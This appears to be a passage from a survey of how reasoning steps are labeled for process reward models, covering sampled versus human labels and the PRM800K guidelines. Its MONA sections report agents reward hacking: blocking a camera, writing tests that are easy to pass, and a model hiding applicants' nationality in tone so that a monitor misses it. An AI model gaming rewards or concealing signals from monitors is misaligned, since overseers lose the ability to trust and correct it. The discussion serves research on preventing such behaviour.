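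Wang and colleagues had earlier found that their labels worked better than PRM800K for selecting solutions to MATH problems. They suggested this was because they had more data and because PRM800K's solutions were unlike those their solver wrote. In the Qwen team's test, PRM800K did slightly better than Wang and colleagues' data, so the ranking seems to depend on the models involved.

The F1 scores also varied a great deal with the difficulty of the problems:

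| Source of problems | Sampled, Qwen team's data | Model grader | People, PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 74.0 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| MATH (competition) | 47.3 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.4 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 19.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |

Sampled labels were the best of the three on grade-school problems but did poorly on olympiad problems. The model trained on them located the first error in only 12.7% of faulty OlympiadBench solutions and accepted only 41.3% of flawless ones, whereas the model trained on the grader's labels accepted 97.1% of flawless ones. One would expect a model to reject flawless solutions when many sound steps in its training data were marked bad because the completer couldn't finish the problem.

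Zhang and colleagues also checked where several published process reward models gave their lowest scores. In four of them, including the Math-Shepherd model, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The lowest score has a large effect on a solution's overall score when step scores are multiplied, and determines it when the minimum is used, so these models were often choosing solutions by their answers, much as an outcome reward model does. Sampling isn't the only possible cause, since two of the four got their step scores from a model trained on whole-solution labels.

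For models trained on sampled labels, the last step's score selected solutions better than the product or minimum of the step scores did. The reverse was true for human and grader labels. Each sampled score already estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Suppose a correct four-step solution to a hard problem has values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. Their product is 0.09, which penalizes the solution for early uncertainty, while the last value is 1. But a developer who uses only the last score is again grading the outcome instead of the steps.

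### Right answers that contain wrong steps

The selection test counts only final answers, so a reward model may lose credit for correctly rejecting a solution that has the right answer but contains a false step. How much this matters depends on how common such solutions are. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that the share of right-answer solutions with a false step rises with difficulty, from 3.5% for GSM8K to 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

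Sampled labels are especially unreliable for solutions that reach the right answer despite a false step. One model has already got from that step to the right answer, and a similar model sampling continuations will often do so again. Among the 259 Omni-MATH solutions of this kind, a model that the Qwen team trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 1.2%. The one trained on PRM800K still did poorly, locating it in 28.2%.

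Those rates are from 2024, and figures for newer models vary. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, the rate was 16%. On engineering problems, *EngTrace* (2025) reports that a model grader flagged a step in about 1% of right-answer solutions by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 5% of those by Claude Sonnet 5. These figures could be too high or too low. When experts checked the grader, only 7 of its 15 flags in right-answer solutions were real errors, and it found only about a third of the flawed steps, even with an arithmetic checker.

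The rate can also differ between models that look equally capable. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) checked by hand whether models that found the right final answer had also given a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy but differed substantially in how often their proofs were valid. None of these studies repeats ProcessBench with current models, so they don't show how far its rates have fallen on the same kinds of problem.

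### The case for forecasting success

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a process reward model, which evaluates whether the current step is correct, from a *value model*, which predicts whether the solution will succeed. Gadetsky and colleagues draw the same distinction and note that the literature sometimes calls both process reward models. On this view, sampled labels are a reasonable way to train a value model, but it is a mistake to treat their forecasts as judgments of correctness.

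Estimating how likely each unfinished solution is to succeed helps a search with a limited budget choose which ones to continue. A valid step is little use if it begins an argument that the solver can't complete. Setlur and colleagues go further and argue that step rewards should help the solver reach a correct final answer. A solver may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to a solution, and rewarding steps only for being correct would discourage it from exploring them.

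Their results support using progress for this purpose. Searching with a model trained to predict progress was over 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards improved accuracy by over 6% and made training five to six times as sample-efficient. These comparisons are with outcome reward models, so they don't show whether progress would also beat good labels for local validity.

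The other argument is that training on outcomes can teach a model to recognize correct steps anyway. The outcome reward model that Uesato and colleagues trained on grade-school problems agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer and comparing it with the solution's. Using the model to select solutions also cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with the right answer, so the model must have been using something besides the answer.

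The effect probably depends on the kind of problem, as Uesato and colleagues caution. The two kinds of label will mostly agree when wrong steps seldom lead to right answers, as on GSM8K, where ProcessBench's rate is 3.5%, but they can't when the rate is 51.8%. The human labels also didn't test only local validity, because the instructions counted a step as a mistake if the solver would have to undo it to reach the solution.

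*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers more recent evidence that a reward model can learn to find errors from outcomes. Every step was labeled good if the final answer was right and bad if it was wrong. To limit the damage from false labels, the reward model could assign some probability to a third option, a "buffer" between right and wrong. Trained on Math-Shepherd's problems and solutions, it reached an F1 of 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for a model trained on the sampled labels. Much of the gain came from giving extra weight to the final step, where the outcome label is most reliable. However, F1 varied erratically with the amount of training data, from 49.1 with a fifth of it to 41.7 with two-fifths and 53.0 with all of it.

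### Cleaning sampled labels

Since sampled labels are easy to produce, much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has tried to make them more accurate. Ding and colleagues correct for the completer's ability by dividing a step's success rate by *p*₀, the completer's success rate on the whole problem, and capping the result at 1. The sound step with 5% success gets a 1 if the completer solves the problem only 5% of the time. The wrong step with 10% success gets 0.125 if the completer usually solves 80%. They apply this correction to steps near the first one from which every ending fails, and use ordinary hard labels for earlier steps.

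The correction compares each step with the start of the problem, so it can miss a mistake that follows good work. If early steps raise the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9 and an error lowers it to 0.5, the error is still labeled 1. To save computing, Ding and colleagues also skip sampling for problems that the model usually solves and accept any solution with the right answer, which leaves any false steps in it labeled good. Even so, their method reached an F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 for PRM800K. They report this as a rise from 19.9, but Sun and colleagues list the same 19.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct without reward-model training, so the increase may not isolate the effect of cleaning.

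*SAPO* (2026) reduces the number of continuations in another way. A reward model first scores all the steps and picks the likely first error. The completer samples endings only around that point, and the corrected labels train the reward model for the next round. The saving depends on the reward model picking roughly the right step, because sampling can't correct mistakes in parts of the solution it doesn't cover.

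Xie and colleagues target false steps that get good labels because the completer repairs them. A model grader checks whether each successful ending contains a later step that explicitly corrects the step under test, and endings that do are counted as failures. Applied to "the total is 83", this check would discount the endings that later subtract 16. It wouldn't catch "there are 34 multiples of 3 and 17 of 6", because the two errors cancel and an ending can reach 67 without correcting either.

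After this correction, Xie and colleagues train a reward model, replace labels that differ sharply from its scores, and train again. F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the corrected ones and 57.4 after the repeated training. They justify replacing labels by arguing that few errors remain after the correction. However, in their own check with the same completer and grader, only 69% of the corrected labels matched human grades. The repeated training evidently helped, but their explanation of why is doubtful.

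The Qwen team addressed this with *consensus filtering*. They sampled continuations, asked a model grader to judge the same steps, and kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A reward model trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all of the grader's labels, and much better than one trained on all of the labels from sampling. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also singles out this kind of filtering as a way to make automatic labels more reliable.

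A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger dataset, filtered from 3 million samples to 1.5 million, reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% accuracy in choosing among eight solutions. It beat both the model trained on PRM800K and the method of choosing the most common answer. Filtering achieves this partly by removing samples on which the sampling test and the grader disagree. For example, it would remove a solution with two errors that cancel out, because the solution would pass the sampling test but fail the grader's.

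## Instructions that ask people whether a step leads to the goal

A labeler can also judge whether a step leads to the goal by reading it and thinking ahead, without completing the solution many times. Several guidelines ask for this judgment, usually along with a judgment of correctness. They combine the two differently, which matters most for incorrect steps that do no harm and correct steps that don't help reach the goal.

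### The "major mistake" rule

Uesato and colleagues told their labelers that a step is a "major mistake" if "the information expressed is incorrect", or if the solver could no longer reach the correct solution "without undoing that step".

A step passes the second condition if at least one way of finishing the solution, keeping all the steps so far, reaches the correct solution, even if a real solver would rarely find it. In the counting problem, a solver might propose to test all 100 numbers one by one. A weak model might lose count 19 times out of 20, which would give the step a soft label of 0.05. The step still isn't a major mistake, because the method can reach 67.

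With sampled continuations, a step also needs only one success to get a good hard label. But one particular model has to produce that success within a few attempts, and a continuation counts even if it undoes the step. So "the total is 50 + 33 = 83" can get a good hard label, although the major-mistake rule rejects it on both conditions.

Most steps that fail the second condition probably also contain false information. The condition matters on its own when a step commits the solver to an approach without making a claim. Suppose the solver writes, "Set the odd numbers aside and work only with the 50 even ones." A labeler checking local validity would accept this as a plan because it contains no false statement. But 17 of the numbers that belong in the total are odd multiples of 3, so the solver can't reach 67 without bringing the odd numbers back.

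| Step | Incorrect information? | Must the solver undo it? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 50 multiples of 2" | No | No | Correct |
| "100 is even" | No | No | Correct |
| "Test all 100 numbers one by one" | No | No | Correct |
| "There are 34 multiples of 3 and 17 of 6" | Yes | Not to reach 67 | Major mistake |
| "The total is 50 + 33 = 83" | Yes | Yes | Major mistake |
| "Set the odd numbers aside" | No | Yes | Major mistake |
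| "Try a third of 100" | Not as a proposal | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the definition doesn't explain what counts as undoing a step. A third of 100 is 33.3, which the solver has to revise to 33. If that revision counts as undoing, a sensible experiment is a major mistake. Dead ends raise the same problem, because a solver can always ignore a true but useless line and write a complete solution underneath. If ignoring a line counts as undoing it, every abandoned approach fails the second condition; otherwise, almost no true statement can fail it. Labelers could reasonably choose either reading, and their choice determines whether they penalize exploration.

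Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPRM*, reused the definition under the name "significant error". Their own method avoids human step labels, but they needed some to train the process reward models they compared it with. They changed two words, replacing incorrect information with incorrect "reasoning" and undoing a step with "revising" it. "Try a third of 100" fails more clearly on this wording, since the solver certainly has to revise 33.3. They also applied the definition to yes-or-no questions of common knowledge, such as whether the anchors on a Brazilian television network speak Chinese. It is hard to think of a true statement that makes the right answer to such a question unreachable, so nearly all the steps labeled as errors on these questions probably met the first condition.

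### False steps in solutions with right answers

Uesato and colleagues used the same instructions to measure trace error, which is how often solutions with the right answer contain a wrong step. The second condition can hardly matter in these solutions, because the solver reached the answer and so undid any step that had to be undone. Labelers therefore mostly find false information.

One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers correctly worked out that he uses 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer, 12. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because its reasoning is bad, so it isn't typical. But it shows why the first condition has to be checked separately, since the false statement didn't prevent a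 correct solution.

Two labelers checked 200 solutions with the right answer from each system. In the table, the low end of each range counts solutions where both labelers found an error, and the high end counts those where at least one did.

| Training | How the answer was selected | Wrong final answers | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
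| Five examples, then final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Five examples, then outcome model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

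The systems with trace errors of 12.4% and 3.5% got similar numbers of final answers wrong, but they differ in both training and selection, and their ranges overlap. Changing only the selecting model, from outcome to process, lowered trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%, which is well within the noise. Changing only the training reward, from final answers to the outcome model's scores, lowered it from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the outcome model's tendency to agree with human step labels.

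The experiment gives fairly good evidence that training directly on answers leaves false steps in place, but only weak evidence that labels for major mistakes remove more of them than an outcome model does. It dates from 2022 and covers one 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems.

### Wordings that ask whether a step contributes

Other guidelines have labelers judge directly whether a step helps. In *PSPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) had people label steps in short quantitative reasoning problems. Labelers were to mark a step positive if it was accurate and helped derive the correct answer, neutral if it was correct but didn't help, and negative if it contained an error or was irrelevant. A false step therefore can't be labeled positive, even if it leads to the right answer.

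The boundary between neutral and negative is less clear. "100 is even" is correct and doesn't help, which makes it neutral, but a labeler could also call it irrelevant, which makes it negative. The choice hardly affects the reward, because Li and colleagues used only the probability of the positive label as the step's score, so a reward model that classifies the step correctly will give it a low score under either label. A standard of local validity would instead rate the step as highly as any other correct step. About a tenth of the labels were neutral before Li and colleagues duplicated neutral and negative steps to balance the training data.

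*Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a model grader, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to judge whether each step "contributes positively to reaching the correct solution". A note at the end of the grading prompt reserves the negative label for steps that are "clearly incorrect and prevent the solution from progressing". A step must therefore both be false and block the solution to get the negative label, whereas either fault is enough to make a step bad under the major-mistake rule.

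| Step | Major-mistake rule | PSPO criteria | Step-KTO note |
|---|---|---|---|
| "100 is even" | Good | Neutral or negative | Positive |
| "34 multiples of 3 and 17 of 6" | Bad | Negative | Positive |
| "Set the odd numbers aside" | Bad | Neutral | Positive |
| "The total is 83", and the solver stops there | Bad | Negative | Negative |

A grader that took the note literally would also approve "there are 2 days in a day". It might not take the note literally, since the prompt also instructs it to consider the step's accuracy. But elsewhere in the paper, Lin and colleagues describe the resulting signal as a measure of whether each step is "locally valid". A reader relying on that description would expect the grader to reject the 34 and 17, which the prompt allows it to accept.

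### Actions that are neither true nor false

A guideline for mathematics can leave out the question of whether a step is useful, because labelers can usually check whether the step is true. The question is harder to leave out for an agent that operates a phone or computer, because tapping "Settings" is neither true nor false and doesn't follow from the previous tap the way one line of algebra follows from another. A labeler can still judge whether the tap makes sense given the instruction and what is on the screen.

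For *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected labels of this kind for about 52,000 actions by Android agents. Labelers decided whether each action contributed positively or negatively to completing the user's instruction. They could also press an "unsure" button, and the team discarded those cases.

The criteria for GPT-4o were more detailed. It wrote explanations for the labels, and the team also tested it as a replacement for the labelers. An action was good if it made direct progress, completed a necessary sub-task, removed an obstacle, corrected a mistake or was a sensible attempt to find a control. It was bad if it contradicted the instruction, made no sense, made no progress, made an earlier error worse or didn't match the agent's stated reasoning. For instance, an agent that had opened the Calculator instead of the Clock got a good grade for returning to the home screen.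 An agent that had to delete the contact "John Smith" got a bad grade for confirming the deletion of "John Appleseed".

These criteria cover much more than whether a step leads to success. A labeler who approves a sensible search for a control is judging whether an expert would find the step reasonable, since the search may fail. If an agent says it will tap the Wi-Fi switch and then taps Bluetooth, the labeler can see the inconsistency without predicting the outcome. But the grade is a single 1 or 0, so a developer can't tell whether an action was unsound or merely unhelpful.

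It also doesn't separate a wasted tap from an irreversible one. The idea of undoing a step is vague in mathematics but quite concrete for agents. An agent can leave the wrong app by pressing Back, but it may have no way to restore a deleted contact. A guideline for agents could ask separately whether a step can be undone.

More accurate labels seem to have helped the agent. Experts who checked 100 labels from each source judged 98% of the human labels correct, compared with 86% from GPT-4o with a basic prompt and 92% with an improved one. Chen, Ji and colleagues then trained a reward model on each set of labels and used it to choose among the agent's candidate actions. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, the agent's success rate was 32.8% without a reward model, 33.6% with the basic-prompt labels, 34.4% with the improved-prompt labels and 36.2% with the human labels. However, the gap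 between the human labels and the better GPT-4o labels is about two tasks.

Coding has the same difficulty. Opening a file or running a program is neither true nor false, and even a correct step may not serve the goal. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained an agent to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. One problem was to determine whether a triangle is isosceles. Ten tests that all use isosceles triangles would each be correct, but a program that always returns "True" would pass them all. The reward for the tests depended on their validity and correctness but not on their coverage. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited this by writing correct tests that were easy to pass. It scored well on its own tests and badly on a hidden set of good ones.

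A labeler who asked whether the tests would catch a bad program might have prevented this. But asking about usefulness risks approving steps the user wouldn't want. If a user tells a phone agent to free up storage, deleting all the user's photos contributes to that goal. The labeler has to judge whether the user would want that, and "contributes to the goal" doesn't make this requirement explicit.

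### Why a forecast need not reward tampering

Having labelers grade steps by where they lead may seem to bring back the dangers of training on results, such as *tampering* (corrupting the process that measures those results).

Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly. If it is trained to maximize their total satisfaction over time, it can earn more reward by nudging them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action individually, and each action is rewarded only by its own rating, a nudge may still raise later ratings, but those don't count toward the action that caused them. Training therefore doesn't favor the nudge, though it could still happen. The alternative is to penalize tampering, which works only when someone can detect it, and it isn't obvious how anyone would detect a gradual change in users'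 preferences.

For the formal argument, Uesato and colleagues cite 2020 work on *decoupled approval*, a family of training algorithms that keep feedback from depending directly on outcomes. They call this a particularly pure version of process-based feedback.

This argument concerns when and how the labeler makes the rating. The rating can rest entirely on what the labeler expects to happen. As long as the labeler gives it before the results are known, the agent can't raise it by changing the results.

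Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a training method on this distinction. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Write *x*ᵢ for the situation at step *i*, *a*ᵢ for the action and *r* for the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximizes

*r*(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + the expected value of all later rewards,

whereas MONA chooses the one that maximizes

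*r*ᴵ(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ).

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent still learns to act for the long term, but only in ways whose value the overseer can see.

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in a small simulated world where an agent has to push a box into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. There are two boxes, so the agent can block the camera with one and then push both in for two rewards. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learns to do this, because the later rewards count toward the move that blocks the camera. Under MONA, the agent gets only the immediate reward for that move and the overseer's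 approval. The researchers based the approval on the value of positions under the intended behavior, which gives no credit for a second box pushed in out of the camera's view. The agent trained with MONA pushed one box in and stopped.

Labeling steps doesn't by itself stop a model from being rewarded for a step that raises the scores of later ones. Chen, Ji and colleagues scored every action of their phone agent, but their training algorithm also credits each action with the scores of later actions. This gives the agent an incentive to reach screens where later actions score well, though it may never find a way to exploit that incentive. Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode when they trained a solver on process scores, so no step received credit for later scores.

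### The loan experiment

In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. The model could therefore do only moderately well unless it encoded nationality in the rewrite without the monitor detecting it, which would let it be right every time.

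The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, while its monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewrite. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as "resulting in a very low debt-to-income ratio", but those of an otherwise identical English teacher as "leaving very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's performance fell sharply.

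The MONA agent received the same rewards at each step. It scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

This is good evidence that limiting how far ahead training looks can prevent tampering. It is weaker evidence about approving steps for their usefulness, because the only approval for the first step was the monitor's narrow check. Even that check had little effect, since in one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still concealed nationality.

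Another test by Farquhar and colleagues is more relevant to step labels. They kept the short-sighted training but changed the source of approval. They passed the rewrite to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and used its loan decision as the score, instead of asking a model to rate the rewrite. The agent again learned to encode nationality, because doing so led the fixed copy to make decisions that scored better.

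This matters because a person's forecast and a sampled label can estimate the same quantity. In MONA's theoretical analysis, the approval for an action is the expected future reward if an expert takes over from there, and an agent that maximizes it does at least as well as the expert. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, this approval is the step's success likelihood when the expert completes the solution. Only the sampled label depends on observing what follows the step, and MONA's rules accordingly exclude labels computed from continuations. A reward model trained on such labels and then frozen would also score a step before the solver continues, but it could have learned to reward whatever made the continuations succeed, including a hidden signal.

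A person's forecast can fail in the same way if it is accurate for reasons the person doesn't examine. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who uses a prediction market to estimate how well each loan review will turn out. The traders might notice the coded nationality, correctly expect a high score, and bid the price up. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it. In the safest forecasts on their list, overseers ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. They expect the best compromise will often be for overseers to predict how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. With both kinds of forecast, overseers approve an action only if they can see why it helps.

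### Steps that only look promising

An agent that can't gain by changing the results might still learn to influence the labeler's forecast by writing steps that impress the labeler but achieve nothing. Farquhar and colleagues accept this objection. Their formal analysis shows that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but does have an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. Letting the agent justify its action before the overseer rates it may make this problem worse.

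Farquhar and colleagues reply that deception within one step is usually easier to detect and prevent than deception planned over many steps, where early actions can weaken later checks. Developers should make each step no larger than overseers can evaluate accurately, and use other methods to improve the evaluation itself. Farquhar and colleagues call this a pragmatic argument, and it depends on how accurate the evaluation is. In the coding experiment, for example, the agent could cheat in a single step by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers. MONA does not prevent this, but anyone who reads the program can see it.

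The reply is fairly strong for written mathematics, because a line of a solution is short and a labeler can check whether it is true as well as whether it looks promising. Under the major-mistake rule or the PSPO criteria, an impressive false step still fails if the labeler catches the error. A guideline that covers only contribution omits this check, and for many agent actions there is no simple way to check truth. Uesato and colleagues also expect the danger to be greater outside mathematics, where manipulation and other bad behavior can improve the measured outcome.

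Relying on the overseer's foresight can also penalize good steps whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. Top players at first took Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, for a blunder, but later recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because the move's value depended on foresight that surprised human experts. A labeler judging the move at the time would probably have marked it down.

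## Steps a competent person might reasonably try: the PRM800K guidelines

Under OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K, labelers can give the top grade to a step that looks sensible but turns out not to help solve the problem. Lightman and colleagues published the instructions with the dataset. In the version for the project's second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, the grades are Great, Okay and Bad, corresponding to the positive, neutral and negative labels in the data.

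The grades depend heavily on what the labeler thinks a good problem-solver would do, so the labelers' backgrounds matter. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum, Lightman (2023) recalled that the team ended up hiring mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted something like a teaching assistant's job.

### What makes a step Great

A Great step has to meet four conditions:

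- *Correct*: nothing it states is wrong.
- *Verifiable*: a labeler can confirm it in about 30 seconds. Using a calculator or quickly looking up a theorem is fine, but a step that takes pencil and paper to check is Bad.
- *Appropriate*: it fits the steps before it. It may also point out an earlier mistake that went unnoticed.
- *Insightful*: it is among the "reasonable things a smart human might try while solving the problem".

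The 30-second rule sets a practical limit on how much a step can leave out, while guidelines that require only "sufficient" justification leave that limit to the labeler. Under OpenAI's rule, "the answer is 67" is Bad as a complete solution to the counting problem, because a final answer must also clearly follow from the earlier reasoning. However, a true but terse step gets the same label as a false one, so the first negative label in a PRM800K solution may mark a true statement. Papers that use the dataset usually call that label the first error.

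The fourth condition is that an expert might reasonably try the step. A step can qualify even if it is "ultimately the wrong direction (but not immediately obviously a wrong direction)". The stated reason is to "teach the AI to learn how to recover" from attempts that don't work out right away.

Lightman and colleagues give an example of a solution with several such attempts. The problem is to find the odd number *t* between 0 and 23 for which *t*(*t* + 2) leaves remainder 1 on division by 23. The solver rewrites this as the condition that (*t* + 1)² leaves remainder 2, then tries *t* + 1 = 3, which gives 9 and fails. Setting *t* + 1 = 5 gives 25, which works, but then *t* is 4, which isn't odd. The solver tries the negative root, gets *t* = −6, and adds 23 to reach the right answer, 17. The reward model trained on PRM800K ranked this solution highest of 1,860. The model multiplies its step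 scores, so it can't have scored the failed guess very low.

The labels give credit for recovering from a wrong direction but usually not for correcting a false statement, because labelers in the second phase stopped at the first Bad step. Lightman and colleagues also used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and never trained the solver on its scores, so their results can't show whether accepting wrong directions teaches a model to recover from them.

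### Where success comes back in

Several other clauses require the labeler to consider where a step leads. A step is Bad if it suggests something unreasonable for the problem, derails the solution, sends it in circles or leads to an "immediately obvious dead end". A correct step that makes no progress is only Okay. In the paper, Lightman and colleagues define a positive step as one that meets the requirements for a neutral step and also "progresses towards the solution".

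Applied to steps from the counting problem, the instructions would probably give these labels:

| Step | Label | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|
| "There are 50 multiples of 2" | Great | Meets all four |
| "100 is even" | Okay | Correct but adds nothing |
| "34 multiples of 3 and 17 of 6" | Bad | Wrong, though the total comes to 67 |
| "The total is 50 + 33 = 83" | Bad | Wrong, even if a later step repairs it |
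| "Try a third of 100" | Great or Bad | Whether the labeler sees at once that it fails |
| "Test all 100 numbers one by one" | Okay or Bad | Whether the labeler finds it slow or unreasonable |

The third and fourth steps cannot be good, however likely they are to lead to success, because expected success matters only for steps that are already correct. This is an important difference from sampled labels, under which both steps can be good.

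The fifth step shows how much a label can depend on the word "immediately". A labeler who notices that 100 isn't a multiple of 6 will see that the attempt can't give a whole number, while another may see only a sensible shortcut, and both are following the instructions. Labelers do have to predict where a step will lead, but only a very short way ahead, and a direction counts against the step only if it visibly fails. A direction with a one-in-five chance of success passes, and so does one that has no chance but looks promising.

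The paper's definition of a positive step is harder to reconcile with the wrong-direction clause. Taken literally, the definition would make a step in the wrong direction neutral at best, because such a step doesn't progress toward the solution. "Progress" most likely means advancing a reasonable approach, whether or not it succeeds. The description of Okay steps supports this reading, since it covers steps that make progress "along a direction" but put off anything decisive. Labelers also worked from the instructions, not the paper's summary, so where the two conflict, the instructions are better evidence of what the labels mean.

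### Two worked examples

The instructions illustrate stalling with the problem of finding the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A solver starts listing the last digits of successive powers of 2, which are 2, 4, 8, 6, 2, and so on. The digits repeat every four powers, and 10,000 is a multiple of 4, so the answer is 6.

When a solution lists powers of 2, the early lines are Great because they help to reveal the pattern. If the list goes on too long, the solver is putting off the observation that matters, and labelers should switch to Okay. OpenAI told them they could reasonably switch anywhere from 2⁶ to 2¹⁰. Labelers should also mark a step Bad if it leads into a repetitious pattern that the solver should obviously stop, so a line listing 2⁴⁰ would presumably be Bad even if it is correct.

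Every line in the list would get the same grade if steps were judged only on local validity. Soft labels based on the likelihood of success might not separate the lines either, because a solver that has written out nine powers is probably at least as likely to spot the pattern as one that has written three. The ninth line is worse because it adds little, so the Okay grade is closer to a measure of progress than of expected success. The grade also depends on how many similar lines came before, so a reward model can't learn to recognize stalling from the wording of a step alone.

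The other example is a solution to *x*² + *x* = 0 that loses one of the two answers:

1. The equation is equivalent to *x*(*x* + 1) = 0. (Great)
2. If *x* is not 0, we can divide by *x* to get *x* + 1 = 0. (Great, or perhaps Okay)
3. Answer: *x* = −1. (Bad)

Line 2 is true because it states its condition. The mistake comes in line 3, which ignores the case *x* = 0. Labels for local validity would also mark line 3 as the mistake. Sampling would probably penalize line 2 as well. Suppose a completer finishes correctly 95% of the time from line 1 but only 60% of the time from line 2, because it sometimes drops the condition. Line 2 would then have a progress score of −0.35 despite being true.

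OpenAI's labelers could express the same worry more mildly. The instructions allow them to rate line 2 Okay because it creates "a little confusion" about what happens when *x* is 0. A labeler who chooses Okay for this reason is considering how a correct line might mislead the solver.

A companion example turns the problem into a proof, apparently of the claim that every solution is an integer. The solver divides by *x* as before, notes that −1 is an integer and declares the proof finished. The last step is Bad, even though the claim is true, because the proof never covers *x* = 0. If the solver also notes that 0 is an integer, every step is good. Checking the answer is therefore not enough to label a final step, because the solution must also be complete.

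### What a neutral label means

Lightman and colleagues explain the neutral label in two ways. In the main text, it indicates ambiguity, for instance when a step is "subtly misleading" or is a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. In the appendix on labeling, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and its only shortcoming is that it makes no progress. A step with some other flaw could therefore be neutral under the first explanation but not under the second.

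Later work repeats both accounts of the neutral label. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* describes it as a way to defer the labeler's uncertainty in borderline cases. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes it to mean that a step is correct but makes no progress.

The instructions mostly support Xia and colleagues. They describe Okay steps as reasonable and verifiably correct but redundant or stalling, such as repeating the problem or writing "Great job!". But line 2 of the equation above can be Okay for being slightly confusing, which fits the main text's account better. Labelers also had an Unsure option for statements that fit none of the grades. If they were unsure between two grades, they were to pick one they could justify instead of using that option. For a problem about *n*!, for example, writing out the definition could be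 Great because the solution starts from it, or Okay because everyone knows it.

Labelers can mark plans neutral too. In a sample record that OpenAI released with the data, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The solver restates the problem, then proposes the standard method of factoring both numbers into primes and looking for common factors. The labeler marks both steps neutral, though a proposal that sets the direction for the rest of the solution would seem to qualify as Great. The next step claims that 200,000 is 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is really 320,000, so the labeler marks it negative and the task ends. One record can't show how often labelers treated plans this way, but it does show that positive and neutral labels don't reliably distinguish good plans from filler.

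The neutral category is hard for reward models to learn. Xia and colleagues trained seven models on PRM800K and tested how well each distinguished faulty steps from sound ones, and redundant steps from useful ones. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random pair of steps in the right order, so guessing scores 50%. The best results were 92.8% for faulty steps but only 72.2% for redundant ones. Models that were better at mathematics tended to be better at finding errors but no better at finding redundancy.

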